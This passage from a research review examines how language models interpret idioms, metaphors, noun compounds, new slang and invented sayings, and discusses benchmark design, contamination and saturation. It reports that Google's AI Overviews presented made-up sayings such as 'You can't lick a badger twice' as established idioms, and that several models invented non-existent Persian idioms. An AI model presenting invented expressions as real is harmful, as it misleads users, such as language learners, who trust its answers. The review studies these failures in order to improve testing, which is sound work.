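| Linq-Embed-Mistral | 34.6% | 52.8% | 37.6% | 51.5% |
| BGE-multilingual-gemma2 | 37.5% | 38.9% | 12.7% | 28.5% |

A useful baseline for these scores is a program that finds every text containing the phrase and lists them in random order. It would average 50%, although it can't tell the two senses apart. For a figurative search, only the 20 figurative texts among the 60 it finds would be correct, for a score of 33%. For a literal search, about two-thirds of its top 40 would be correct, for a score of 67%.

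None of the 24 models reached 50% when given the whole text and no instruction. They seem to have matched topics as much as phrases, so a figurative remark about politics brought up other texts about politics. Focusing the models on the phrase raised most of the scores, but part of that gain could come from better phrase matching. The best score without fine-tuning, 59.1%, is only nine points higher than the simple program's.

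The models did better at the top of the list. The researchers also scored the first ten results, giving more weight to the highest places. The simple program would again average about 50%, and the best model, also without fine-tuning, got 78.5%. So it often put texts with the right sense first, even if it missed many of the others.

Golan Hashiloni and colleagues also fine-tuned some of the models to separate the two senses of 22 idioms, which consistently improved their results on other idioms. Stowe and colleagues had found only small gains when they trained RoBERTa on some idioms and tested it on others. The embedding models may have learned something general about literal and figurative uses, or they may have improved just by learning to give less weight to the topic.

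These models are all fairly small, with at most nine billion parameters, and they only compare texts. Their scores are weak evidence of what a large chatbot would do if it could read each text and reason about it.

### Idioms in pictures

Older models that match text to pictures tend instead towards the literal reading. *IRFL* (Yosef, Bitton and Shahaf, 2023) gave such models a figurative phrase and four pictures, and took the picture with the highest matching score as the model's choice. The best model chose correctly for 22% of the idioms, even with their definitions supplied, while guessing would score 25% and people scored 97%. The best score was 66% on similes that state the shared property and 44% on those that leave it out. In at least 92% of errors, the model had chosen a partly literal picture, such as one showing an object named in the phrase. When the only wrong options were unrelated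 pictures, models got 58% to 71% of the idioms right, so their matching did reflect some of the figurative meaning.

Training on other idioms raised one model's accuracy from 5% to 46% when it saw the idioms without definitions. It could have reached 46% without understanding them, because each question had one or two partly literal pictures, and a model that learned to reject those and guess among the rest would get between a third and a half right. With definitions, the trained model reached 58%, which is harder to explain this way.

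*Understanding Figurative Meaning through Explainable Visual Entailment* (Saakyan, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) reused some of these pictures in a dataset called V-FLUTE. The model has to decide whether a picture supports or contradicts a caption. On a small sample of idioms, people had an F1 score of 89 and the best fine-tuned model had 50. On the full test, which also includes metaphors, similes, sarcasm and humour, GPT-4 scored 69 with five examples in the prompt, Claude 3 Opus 68 and Gemini 1.5 Pro 67. Guessing would score about 50.

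Systems in the competition *SemEval-2025 Task 1* did much better (Pickard, Villavicencio and colleagues, 2025). They had to match a sentence containing a phrase such as "bad apple" to one of five pictures: two literal, two figurative and one unrelated. The best English system picked the right picture for 93% of the 15 test sentences. A second test covered all 100 English phrases, including those used in training, but in the opposite sense from before. The same system scored 83% on it, while another fell from 87% to 48%. A system that had learned one sense for each phrase would show such a drop, although 15 sentences are too few for a precise comparison. Three of the 20 teams reported that the language models they used tended to treat phrases as idiomatic regardless of context.

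## What do models do with expressions that are brand new or made up?

The strictest tests of novelty use recent slang, fake idioms and new combinations of ordinary words. Models can often guess what such an expression would mean, but many are bad at recognising that it isn't established.

### New combinations of familiar words

A noun compound joins two nouns without saying how they are related, so the reader has to work that out. A chocolate bunny is made of chocolate, but a birthday cake is made for a birthday. Most compounds aren't figurative, but interpreting a new one requires much the same inference as interpreting a new simile.

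In *From chocolate bunny to chocolate crocodile*, Coil and Shwartz (2023) had GPT-3 explain 110 existing noun compounds and 105 new ones that were rare or absent on the web. They chose the new compounds by counting how often each appeared in C4, a very large collection of web pages, and kept only those they could interpret themselves. Online workers found 95.64% of GPT-3's explanations acceptable for the existing compounds and 83.81% for the new ones. When other workers explained the new compounds, only 73.33% of their explanations were judged acceptable.

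The human score is probably too low. The workers earned 12 cents per compound, which encouraged them to hurry, and the judges rejected some reasonable answers. The study also has no human score for the existing compounds, so it is unclear how much of GPT-3's 12-point drop comes from the new compounds being harder.

One of GPT-3's mistakes looks like recall. It explained "chocolate crocodile" as a large, aggressive African reptile, ignoring the word "chocolate". To see how common recall was, Coil and Shwartz counted how many of the three- to five-word sequences in GPT-3's explanations also appeared in C4. They conclude that its success on new compounds came largely from copying parts of definitions.

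Their figures don't support this well. For existing compounds, 97% of the sequences that also appeared in C4 came from acceptable explanations, but about 96% of all the explanations were acceptable. For new compounds, the figures were 80% and about 84%. Copying therefore hardly distinguished good explanations from bad ones, and for new compounds the good explanations shared less wording with the web than the bad ones did.

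*Systematicity in GPT-3's Interpretation of Novel English Noun Compounds* (Li, Carlson and Potts, 2022) compared GPT-3 with people on 38 new compounds from an earlier experiment. People usually take the first noun to describe how a manufactured thing, like a "stew skillet", is made or used, but to describe an essential property of a natural thing, such as where a "swamp squash" grows. The researchers labelled the relation between the two nouns in each of GPT-3's explanations and compared the mix of relations with people's. With the best prompt and settings, the correlation between the two mixes was .93.

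They then replaced the nouns with nonsense strings. The prompt might define "gmtomflxri" as a tropical yellow fruit and "putrlv" as a piece of furniture, and ask what a "gmtomflxri putrlv" is. The correlation between GPT-3's answers and people's interpretations of the earlier compounds fell to .105, and even at the best setting about a third of the answers were unusable. GPT-3 often reversed the nouns, for example by describing a kind of banana instead of a banana table.

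The two studies seem to disagree about whether GPT-3 could interpret new compounds, but they tested different kinds. Coil and Shwartz combined familiar words in new ways, so a model that had read about chocolate bunnies could use that pattern to interpret "chocolate crocodile". The other study used nonsense words, which gave the model no similar phrases to draw on, only definitions. GPT-3 could apparently generalise to phrases close to those it knew, but not from definitions alone.

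The nonsense test may exaggerate this limit. Strings like "gmtomflxri" are hard to keep track of, and Li and colleagues didn't test people on them. Both studies used versions of GPT-3 from 2022, so they can't show how large the gap is for current models.

### Words and phrases coined after training

New slang allows a cleaner test, because researchers can compare its first known use with a model's cutoff, the date when its training data ends. For *KoAGE*, Kim, Jeon and Lee (2026) collected and dated 4,271 recent Korean words and phrases. Only about a third are multi-word phrases, so the results concern new vocabulary in general more than idioms. Some entries are fairly transparent, such as a 2026 phrase for "one-click artwork", while others are opaque, such as a word for a sudden awkward silence, formed from one syllable of each of three words.

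The researchers asked 21 models to define expressions first used in 2020 or later, either alone or with one sentence showing how people use them. The table gives the percentage of fully correct definitions for some of the models:

| Model | Alone, before cutoff | Alone, after cutoff | With a sentence, before cutoff | With a sentence, after cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.1% | 7.1% | 45.2% | 31.6% |
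| GPT-5 | 51.2% | 21.2% | 70.9% | 49.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.9% | 25.8% | 71.9% | 51.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40.8% | 11.2% | 62.2% | 41.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.5% | 19.5% | 70.0% | 41.5% |
| Average of 13 commercial models | 34.7% | 11.1% | 51.7% | 31.2% |

This is close to the comparison between familiar and unfamiliar expressions that the fine-tuning benchmarks lacked. Seeing the newer expressions in a sentence raised the models' accuracy on them by about 20 points, so the models could infer some of the meanings from context. But even with context, they did about 20 points worse on the newer expressions than on older ones, which suggests that they still relied on memory.

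The scores probably understate what the models inferred. Partly correct definitions scored zero, and GPT-5.6 Sol gave partly correct definitions for another 28% of the newer expressions when it saw them in a sentence. A person may also be unable to work out the full meaning from one sentence, and the results don't include human scores. The samples are small for the newest models, with only 53 expressions for GPT-5.6 Sol.

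For three models, Kim and colleagues also tried web search on KoAGE's newer expressions, this time using the same expressions in every condition:

| Model | Alone | With a sentence | With web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 23% | 42% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 11% | 42% | 65% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 15% | 17% | 52% |

The sentence hardly helped Flash-Lite, but the model could define about half of the expressions after a search. A product that searches the web can therefore seem up to date with slang even if the model behind it is poor at interpreting new expressions.

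As with idioms, transparent expressions were easier to define. Among older expressions, Claude Sonnet 5 defined 51% to 62% of the most transparent ones, depending on the subject area, but only 5% to 8% of the most opaque.

A model may not know an expression even if it appeared before the model's training cutoff. Five models that Kim and colleagues examined more closely could define only 13% to 30% of the expressions from their own cutoff year, probably because few texts had used those expressions yet. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *KoNeoBench*, also suspect that rarity matters. The nine models they tested averaged about 30 to 50 out of 100 on most tests of Korean expressions from 2020 to 2024, although most of the models were released after many of the expressions appeared.

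Models appear to handle new expressions better when the questions are multiple choice. In KoAGE, the commercial models chose the right expression to fill a gap 83.3% of the time, even when the expression was newer than their training data. But they could have done this by ruling out the other three options.

Guessing also matters in *CNeo-Bench* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026), which includes 1,667 Chinese catchphrases and other set phrases, the nearest thing to idioms in these datasets. Kimi-K2.5 defined 67.55% of them correctly and picked the phrase that suited a described situation from four options 75.39% of the time. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the multiple-choice test detects knowledge that written definitions miss. But a model that knew 67.55% of the phrases and guessed the rest would score about 75.7%. The same calculation gives 64.5% for GPT-5.1, which scored 68.77%, leaving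 only about four percentage points unexplained.

Context also helps models understand English slang. *Do Language Models Know Their Slang?* (2026) reports that two models couldn't define "lesbotorium" on its own but inferred its meaning when it appeared in a sentence.

In *SLANG*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested more directly whether models use the context. They took 408 entries from Urban Dictionary, a website where users define slang, all added after GPT-4's training data ended. They then gave each phrase a completely different meaning and had GPT-4 write a new context to match. With step-by-step prompting, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 79.3% on the real meanings to 62.6% on the altered ones. This suggests that it relied partly on the phrase itself, which now pointed to the wrong meaning.

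The researchers' own method, FOCUS, reduced the drop to about three points, from 88.2% to 84.9%. It has the model interpret the sentence both with the phrase visible and with it hidden, then combine the answers. The high scores suggest that the surrounding text was often enough to work out the meaning. The scores also depend on a lenient marking program, which accepted any definition similar enough to the reference.

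### Fake idioms in Persian

Invented idioms test whether a model can tell that an expression isn't established. *FFE-HALLU* (Hosseini, Yousefzadeh and Yaghoobzadeh, 2026) measured how often six models accepted or produced made-up Persian idioms and proverbs.

For one task, the researchers created 200 fake proverbs. They made some by changing a word in a real proverb, so that the sun, rather than the moon, "won't stay behind the clouds", and others by reversing a proverb's meaning. GPT-4o drafted the rest, imitating the form of Persian proverbs or referring to Persian culture, and native speakers checked the results. The researchers asked each model about every fake twice, once whether it was real and once whether it was fake.

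In two other tasks, the models had to supply an idiom or proverb themselves. In one, they had to find an expression for each of 200 meanings, and in the other, a Persian equivalent for each of 200 English expressions. Native speakers marked each answer as correct, real but wrong, or non-existent. The last category included literal phrases and word-for-word translations.

| Model | Accepted a fake (average of both questions) | Produced a non-existent expression from a meaning | Produced a non-existent expression when translating |
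|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 14.5% | 20.5% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 20.8% | 69.5% | 94.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 21.0% | 27.0% | 56.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 33.3% | 42.0% | 62.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 61.8% | 15.0% | 31.0% |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 83.3% | 39.5% | 76.0% |

The test of fakes contains no real expressions, so a model could get a perfect score by rejecting everything. Qwen found the right idiom for only 7% of the meanings, so it may reject fakes because it has learned hardly any Persian idioms. Hosseini and colleagues suggest instead that it can recognise fakes even though it can't produce real idioms. They would need to test it on real idioms to find out which explanation is right.

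The wording of the question also had a large effect. DeepSeek-V3 accepted 63% of the fakes with one wording and 3.5% with the other. A model that tended to give the same answer to both questions would produce this result, because the correct answer is "yes" to one and "no" to the other. The paper's main text and appendix are inconsistent about which wording is which, so it is unclear which answer the model gave more often. Gemma's high rate is more informative because Gemma accepted most of the fakes with both wordings.

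When the models had to supply an expression from its meaning, the prompt instructed them to output only the expression, which left no option to decline. The results therefore show how often models invent an idiom when they have to answer, which could be more often than when they are allowed to decline.

### Google's explanations of invented sayings

In April 2025, people discovered that they could type an invented saying into Google, add the word "meaning" and get a confident explanation from AI Overviews, the AI-written answers at the top of the search results. The best-known example was "You can't lick a badger twice". According to Engadget's *You can trick Google's AI Overviews into explaining made-up idioms*, Google's answer was that you can't deceive someone a second time after tricking them once. The programmer Simon Willison tried "A swan won't prevent a hurricane" and was told that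 a harmless or well-meaning person can't stop a large, destructive event.

Both interpretations are reasonable. "Lick" can mean "defeat", and the badger phrase resembles familiar warnings about being fooled twice. Orland (2025), in *Google search's made-up AI explanations for sayings no one ever said, explained*, partly defends some of these answers. But the answer about the badger, which Tangermann quotes in *You Can't Lick a Badger Twice*, called the phrase an "idiom", and the answer about the swan called that phrase a "saying". A reader learning English would have had no reason to doubt that people use these expressions.

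Adding "meaning" to the searches encouraged this mistake, because it implies that the phrase has one. A person asked the same question might also offer an interpretation without checking whether the saying was real, but most people would probably mention that they had never heard it.

The badger saying is no longer a good test item because news articles have since explained both the phrase and the joke. A newer model could correctly identify it as made up just because that coverage was in its training data. Testers need to keep writing new sayings and avoid publishing them before the test.

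### Scoring the guess and the claim separately

A single mark for "correct" can't handle an answer that interprets an invented saying well but presents it as established. It is better to give one mark for the interpretation and another for what the answer implies about the phrase's status. For the badger saying, the marks might look like this:

| Answer | Interpretation | Status |
|---|---|---|
| It is an idiom meaning that you can't trick someone twice. | Good | Wrong |
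| It doesn't seem to be an established saying, but it could mean that you can't trick someone twice. | Good | Right |
| It doesn't seem to be an established saying. | None | Right |
| It is an old farming proverb about keeping animals clean. | Poor | Wrong |

Marking only the interpretation would make the first two answers look equally good, while marking only the status would give a model that refused to interpret anything new the same score as one that gave a sensible and honest guess.

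To test fairly whether a model can tell established sayings from invented ones, testers should mix the invented sayings with real ones, including rare ones, and report how often the model accepts fakes and rejects real idioms. A model that accepts 15% of fakes is impressive if it also accepts 95% of real idioms, but not if it accepts only 20% of them. A cautious answer such as "I don't know this as an established saying" should count as correct for a fake. It is safer than a flat denial because a phrase missing from dictionaries may still be in use somewhere. For a real idiom, the same answer should count as a gap in knowledge, which is less serious than wrongly claiming that nobody uses the phrase.

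Interpretations are harder to mark because an invented saying has no official meaning. One solution is to collect interpretations from people who haven't seen the saying and accept any that several of them give independently. If people disagree widely, the saying is a poor test of a model's interpretive skill.

Another approach is to use the same phrase in two contexts that give it different meanings, much as Mei and colleagues did. A model would have to change its interpretation to get both right.

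Marking such answers automatically is risky. Hosseini and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro grade the models' idioms, using web search to check whether each one existed. The graders' labels matched the human ones only 58% to 79% of the time, depending on the grader, the task and the model being graded. GPT-4.1 often mistook non-existent expressions for real ones with the wrong meaning, which is the error the test was supposed to catch.

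Testers should ask models both whether a saying is established and what it means. The first question tests whether a model can distinguish established sayings from new or made-up ones. The second tests whether it mentions, without being asked, that a saying isn't established. A model might pass the first test and still mislead people who ask only what a phrase means.

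## Do high scores today show generalisation?

Several models score above 90% on Fig-QA, *FLUTE*'s idioms and *IMPLI*'s metaphors. These scores may not be strong evidence of generalisation, because an item's wording can reveal the answer without the model having to interpret the figure of speech, and newer models may have trained on the test items. Once most models get nearly everything right, a test also can't show which of them generalises better.

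### Clues in the wording

Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri concluded that shared wording affects models' scores more than metaphor does, and they make the same argument about sentence length. They tested seven models, ranging from 4 billion to 72 billion parameters, on five sets of English sentence pairs. Four sets came from figurative benchmarks, whose builders mostly made one sentence in a pair by changing a few words of the other. The fifth, Meta4XNLI, came from general NLI collections, so its metaphors occurred naturally in the text.

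The researchers presented each pair as an inference task, with the answers "entailment" and "other", and as a yes-or-no question, each with and without examples. A fifth prompt, with a longer explanation of the task, worked best overall. They call it "chain-of-thought", but they cut off each answer after five tokens (words or pieces of words), so the models couldn't write out any reasoning. Even Qwen2.5-72B's score on Fig-QA ranged from 77.58% to 85.24%, depending on the prompt.

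The table shows Qwen2.5-72B's results with the longest prompt, before and after another model, Command R+, rewrote the metaphorical sentences literally. Edit distance is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one sentence of a pair into the other.

| Dataset | Pairs | Edit distance | Words per sentence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaphors from Chakrabarty and colleagues | 613 | 6.1 → 24.2 | 7.3 → 8.1 | 95.43% → 88.58% |
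| *IMPLI* metaphors | 668 | 12.4 → 35.2 | 9.1 → 9.7 | 95.04% → 87.57% |
| Meta4XNLI | 598 | 101.4 → 108.4 | 16.0 → 16.7 | 90.47% → 88.63% |
| *FLUTE* metaphors | 248 | 23.6 → 37.2 | 8.7 → 9.9 | 87.50% → 86.69% |
| Fig-QA | 2,188 | 27.3 → 36.3 | 7.0 → 7.6 | 85.24% → 80.57% |

The evidence for overlap is fairly good. Qwen did best on the two datasets with the most similar sentences, and its accuracy fell most on those two when the rewriting made the sentences less alike. But Meta4XNLI doesn't fit this pattern. Its sentences are by far the least alike, yet Qwen did better on it than on FLUTE or Fig-QA.

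Sentence length explains much less. Fig-QA has the shortest sentences and the lowest score. The rewriting added at most about one word per sentence, and accuracy fell least on FLUTE, whose sentences grew the most.

Meta4XNLI is also an imperfect counterexample. Always answering "no" would get about two-thirds of its pairs right if the three original labels were equally common. Some of its pairs also barely depend on a metaphor, such as the one in which "In some cases longer outages are needed" entails "Sometimes longer outages are needed". Natural text avoids the patterns that come from replacing words, but a model may still not have to interpret anything figurative.

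The results on Fig-QA also count against the claim that metaphor hardly matters. With the longest prompt, all four smaller models did better on the literal versions, by 1.5 to 7.3 points, although the sentences had become less alike. The three larger models did worse, by 1.7 to 4.7 points. One would expect this if the smaller models found the comparisons hard and Command R+'s literal rewrites had already interpreted them. The larger models had less to gain from this help and could still lose points to bad rewrites.

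Not every lost point was a real mistake. Command R+ turned "Her mind is a steel trap" into a statement that her mind is sharp and her memory excellent. Qwen then lost the point for denying that she remembers everything, "no matter how insignificant", although someone can have an excellent memory without remembering everything.

Models may also treat an ungrammatical sentence as a sign of metaphor. Ye and colleagues asked models to detect metaphors in ordinary sentences such as "The council appealed by case stated". They then replaced the metaphorical word with a related one that didn't fit the grammar, which gave "The council complainant by case stated". DeepSeek-R1's detection rate rose from 28.68% to 46.41%, and most other models' rates also rose. However, fewer than half of the original sentences had an ungrammatical version, so the two rates were not measured on the same set of sentences.

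In another test, Ye and colleagues asked models for 20 substitutes for a metaphorical word, once with its sentence and once without. The two lists often shared at least one word. For DeepSeek-R1, this happened with more than half of even the unusual metaphors. The researchers suggest that fixed associations between words could mislead a model when a metaphor is new. But with 20 words in each list, a model that used the sentence well could still easily give one of the same words in both, and the researchers warn against concluding that the models ignore context.

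Similar answers from people and models can also hide differences. *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues, 2026) compares ratings of 240 sentences by people and four models on traits such as sarcasm and conventionality. The ratings agreed closely, but people and models differed in which sentences they treated as similar to one another, especially for idioms and Gen Z slang. The models' answers may still be right, but this is a reason not to assume that they reached them as people do.

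The best reply to the worry about surface cues is that a model has to learn a dataset's accidental patterns before it can use them. Boisson and colleagues found in 2023 that models trained to identify metaphors in artificially constructed datasets did nearly as well when either the metaphor or its context was hidden. Phelps and colleagues cite this finding but expect the problem to matter less for models that researchers only prompt, because those haven't trained on the dataset.

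The reply works for patterns such as "nobody" signalling a contradiction, but not for cues a model can use without special training, such as shared wording or the association between rocks and discomfort. It also depends on the dataset not having been in the model's pretraining data.

### Contamination

A test is contaminated if its items, or something close to them, were in a model's training data. Chakrabarty and colleagues' entailment pairs and story test date from 2021, while *IMPLI*, *FLUTE* and Fig-QA date from 2022. A later model's pretraining data may include any of these tests, even the idioms that were held out of fine-tuning.

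The risk varies between datasets. Phelps and colleagues note that FLUTE and MAGPIE are public with their labels, while the noun-compound test is public without them. Many of the sentences in MAGPIE and the noun-compound test came from online sources, so models may have been trained on them as ordinary text. The labels for Fig-QA's test set were at least harder to find, since Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri couldn't get them and used the development set instead.

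*Benchmark Contamination* (2026) describes two kinds of contamination besides copied test items. In the first, a model has seen the material that the items were written from. Idiom tests almost always have this problem, because their definitions come from dictionaries. In the second, the items are new but follow a pattern so common in training that a model can skip the intended reasoning. Newly written similes could fall into this group if enough of them resemble familiar ones.

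#### Searching the training data

When the training data is public, researchers can search it for the test items. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) takes every 50-character stretch of an item that begins at a new word and looks for an exact match:

η = number of stretches found in the training data / total number of stretches

An item is "clean" if η is below 20% and "suspicious" from 20% up to 80%. Items with a higher η fall into a third, more contaminated class.

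Searching training data for long matching strings works badly for short figurative sentences. "Her commitment is as sturdy as plywood" has 38 characters, so it is too short to contain a 50-character match. GPT-3's developers looked for matching runs of 13 words, according to *WinoWhat* (2025), but Fig-QA's sentences average seven words. Searching for shorter strings produces false matches, because an established idiom appears all over the web whether or not the test does.

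Searches for exact copies also miss rewordings. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the public training data of the model Olmo 3 for texts with the same meaning as test items. They covered 1% of the pretraining data and all of the fine-tuning data. They found matches for 78% of the problems in a programming benchmark, and exact copies of about half the puzzles in a logic benchmark.

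They then fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the items in a benchmark. The model's accuracy also improved on the other half, in some cases by as much as on the first, but mostly did not improve on related benchmarks. None of these benchmarks tests figurative language, but a model trained on some of *FLUTE*'s pairs might similarly do better on *FLUTE*'s other idioms without getting any better at idioms elsewhere.

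#### Testing the model's memory

Most companies don't publish their training data, so researchers have to look for signs of it in the model's answers. One method is to hide part of a test item and have the model restore it. A model may have learned an idiom from other text, so completing it doesn't show that the model was trained on the test. It would be stronger evidence if a model were given the oak sentence from Fig-QA, asked for its partner, and answered "plywood", because few models would do that without having been trained on the pair.

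Another method uses the order of a dataset's items. If a model assigns a higher probability to the published order than to shuffled versions, it has probably seen the file. *Excess Separability* (2026) describes this as the most statistically careful test of its kind, but the method requires access to the model's probabilities.

Researchers can also write new items that test the same thing and see whether accuracy drops. *WinoWhat* does this by paraphrasing WinoGrande, the reasoning test on which Liu and colleagues first trained RoBERTa. The new items have to be as hard as the originals, which is difficult to ensure for figurative language because a different expression may be easier or harder to understand. It is safer to keep the expression and rewrite everything around it.

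These methods can disagree widely. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) applied three of them to MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. A text search flagged 13.8% of 513 questions as contaminated, while a test that asked six models to restore hidden parts of the questions flagged 72.5% on average. Rewording 100 questions to refer to things indirectly lowered accuracy by an average of seven points. The paper stresses that all three methods ranked the subject areas alike. But DeepSeek-R1 restored 76.6% of the questions partly and none exactly, which could result from good guessing as easily as from memory.

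#### Checks on figurative tests

Checks on figurative tests are rarer and weaker. *CLIX* (2025) had GPT-3.5 and Llama explain English idioms in Spanish or German, and argued that if the models depended on having seen the idioms, they should do better on those with more Google results. Both models did slightly worse on the more common idioms. The rank correlation between the number of search results and the quality of the explanations was −.18 for GPT-3.5 and −.29 for Llama.

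The researchers take this as evidence against contamination, but it is very weak evidence. The search counts include literal uses of the phrases. Both models may also have learned nearly all of the idioms, in which case the more common ones would have no advantage. And we can't tell from the number of web pages containing an idiom whether a model has seen the dataset's explanation of it.

Ichien and colleagues' check on the Serbian poems was better because they asked GPT-4 to restore the missing lines and compared metaphors that were online with those that weren't. Almheiri and colleagues tried to prevent contamination by having native speakers write new sentences for the idioms in their dataset. However, the idioms themselves were already established, and the dataset is now public.

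Contamination doesn't always affect the score. *Excess Separability* cites work by Magar and Schwartz showing that a model can memorise a test item without using the memory to answer it. GPT-4, whose training data predates Fig-QA, got 91% on it, so newer models could plausibly do as well without having seen the test items.

### Saturation

*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) gives a formula, which it takes from Akhtar and colleagues, for checking whether a test can still separate the best models. Let s₁ be the best score, s_k the lowest among the top k models, and n the number of test items:

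R = (s₁ − s_k) / √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s_k(1 − s_k)) / n^α]

The numerator is the gap between the models and the denominator is the uncertainty in that gap. The exponent α, between 0 and 1, sets how much credit a test gets for having more items. If R is well below 1, the gap is smaller than the uncertainty. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), the top models on the mathematics test Math-500 score between 98.2% and 99.2%, which gives an R of 0.30.

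*FLUTE*'s idioms look just as saturated. Five of the scores in Phelps and colleagues' two studies lie between 0.936 and 0.956. Treating these as accuracies on 250 pairs, and setting α to 0.5 (the value that fits the Math-500 figures), gives an R of about 0.25.

Some tests still separate models. These are accuracies from Almheiri and colleagues' study of 18 languages, where guessing would score 25%:

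| Model | All questions | High-resource sentences | Medium-resource sentences | Low-resource sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.5% | 67.5% | 89.5% | 69.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 74.4% | 65.1% | 90.0% | 68.5% |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 71.0% | 67.5% | 86.9% | 58.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 63.6% | 64.6% | 65.5% | 53.5% |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 57.5% | 69.4% | 59.6% | 42.6% |

With the same α, R for the first column is about 2.6, so the test clearly separates these models, but it is less clear which differences between them it measures. GPT-5.2 did far better in the medium-resource languages than in the high-resource ones, although its accuracy on figurative uses was almost the same in both (about 97%). Most of the gap comes from literal uses, where its accuracy was 76.8% in the medium-resource languages and 35.2% in the high-resource ones. The medium-resource languages also have fewer literal uses,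 with none for the Vietnamese idioms and at least one for only 57% of the Indonesian idioms. Mixtral, the weakest of the five overall, did best on the high-resource sentences because it didn't favour figurative meanings. A single average therefore combines a model's knowledge of idioms with its tendency to read them figuratively or literally by default.

Other tests on which models could still improve also go beyond well-known English expressions. When tested on Korean expressions newer than their training data in the KoAGE benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 fully defined fewer than half, even when given an example sentence. *G-IdiomAlign* (2026) tests whether models can match idioms across languages, and their accuracy was consistently lower when the matching idiom was in a language other than Chinese or English. All of these models are weaker than the strongest ones of late 2026,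 which may have closed some of the gaps.

Stricter scoring can make an easy test informative again. In *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), the five best models got 96% to 98% of easy questions right on a single try, but averaged 86% when a question counted only if they got every repeat and close variant right.

A model that gets 95% of a well-made test right has done the task well, so saturation isn't evidence against the model. The test's builders then need harder items to learn more.

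### What a sound test needs

A sound test would compare familiar expressions with new ones, which the story test didn't do. The two groups should be equally transparent and appear in equally clear sentences. Each group also needs enough different expressions, and ten questions about one simile don't count as ten expressions. Suppose a model gets 95% of the familiar expressions and 85% of the new ones right. With 50 expressions in each group, that gap would fall short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, but with 200 in each it would be well past it.

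If a model's training data is public, researchers can search that data for each expression to decide which group it belongs in. For other models, they have to rely on when the expression was coined or written. The new expressions should also appear in more than one question format, since Spiesberger and colleagues found that training on some of a benchmark's items can help a model with the rest.

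Each item should have a partner with a different answer, and a model should get credit only if it gets both right. The partner could put the same phrase in a context that makes it literal, or change the vehicle of a simile, as Fig-QA does by swapping oak and plywood. The same people should write both versions, so that a model can't tell them apart by style, or by length as it can in the dataset by Mi and colleagues.

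Testers should then run the same model on the items without the figure of speech, and again without the context, as the story test did in the version that hid the story. If either score is close to the score on the full items, the items don't require the model to combine the figure of speech with its context.

People, including some who don't know the expressions, should answer the same items to check that readers can work out the new expressions and that these aren't harder than the familiar ones.

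Finally, testers should record when they wrote each item and keep most of the items private. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) recommends keeping a held-out set and checking whether models have already seen the source material. Kelly and colleagues published about a fifth of their questions and kept the rest private. Even a private set can leak, because testing a commercial model means sending it the questions. To limit this, testers can use only some of the private items in each round, then replace those with new ones.
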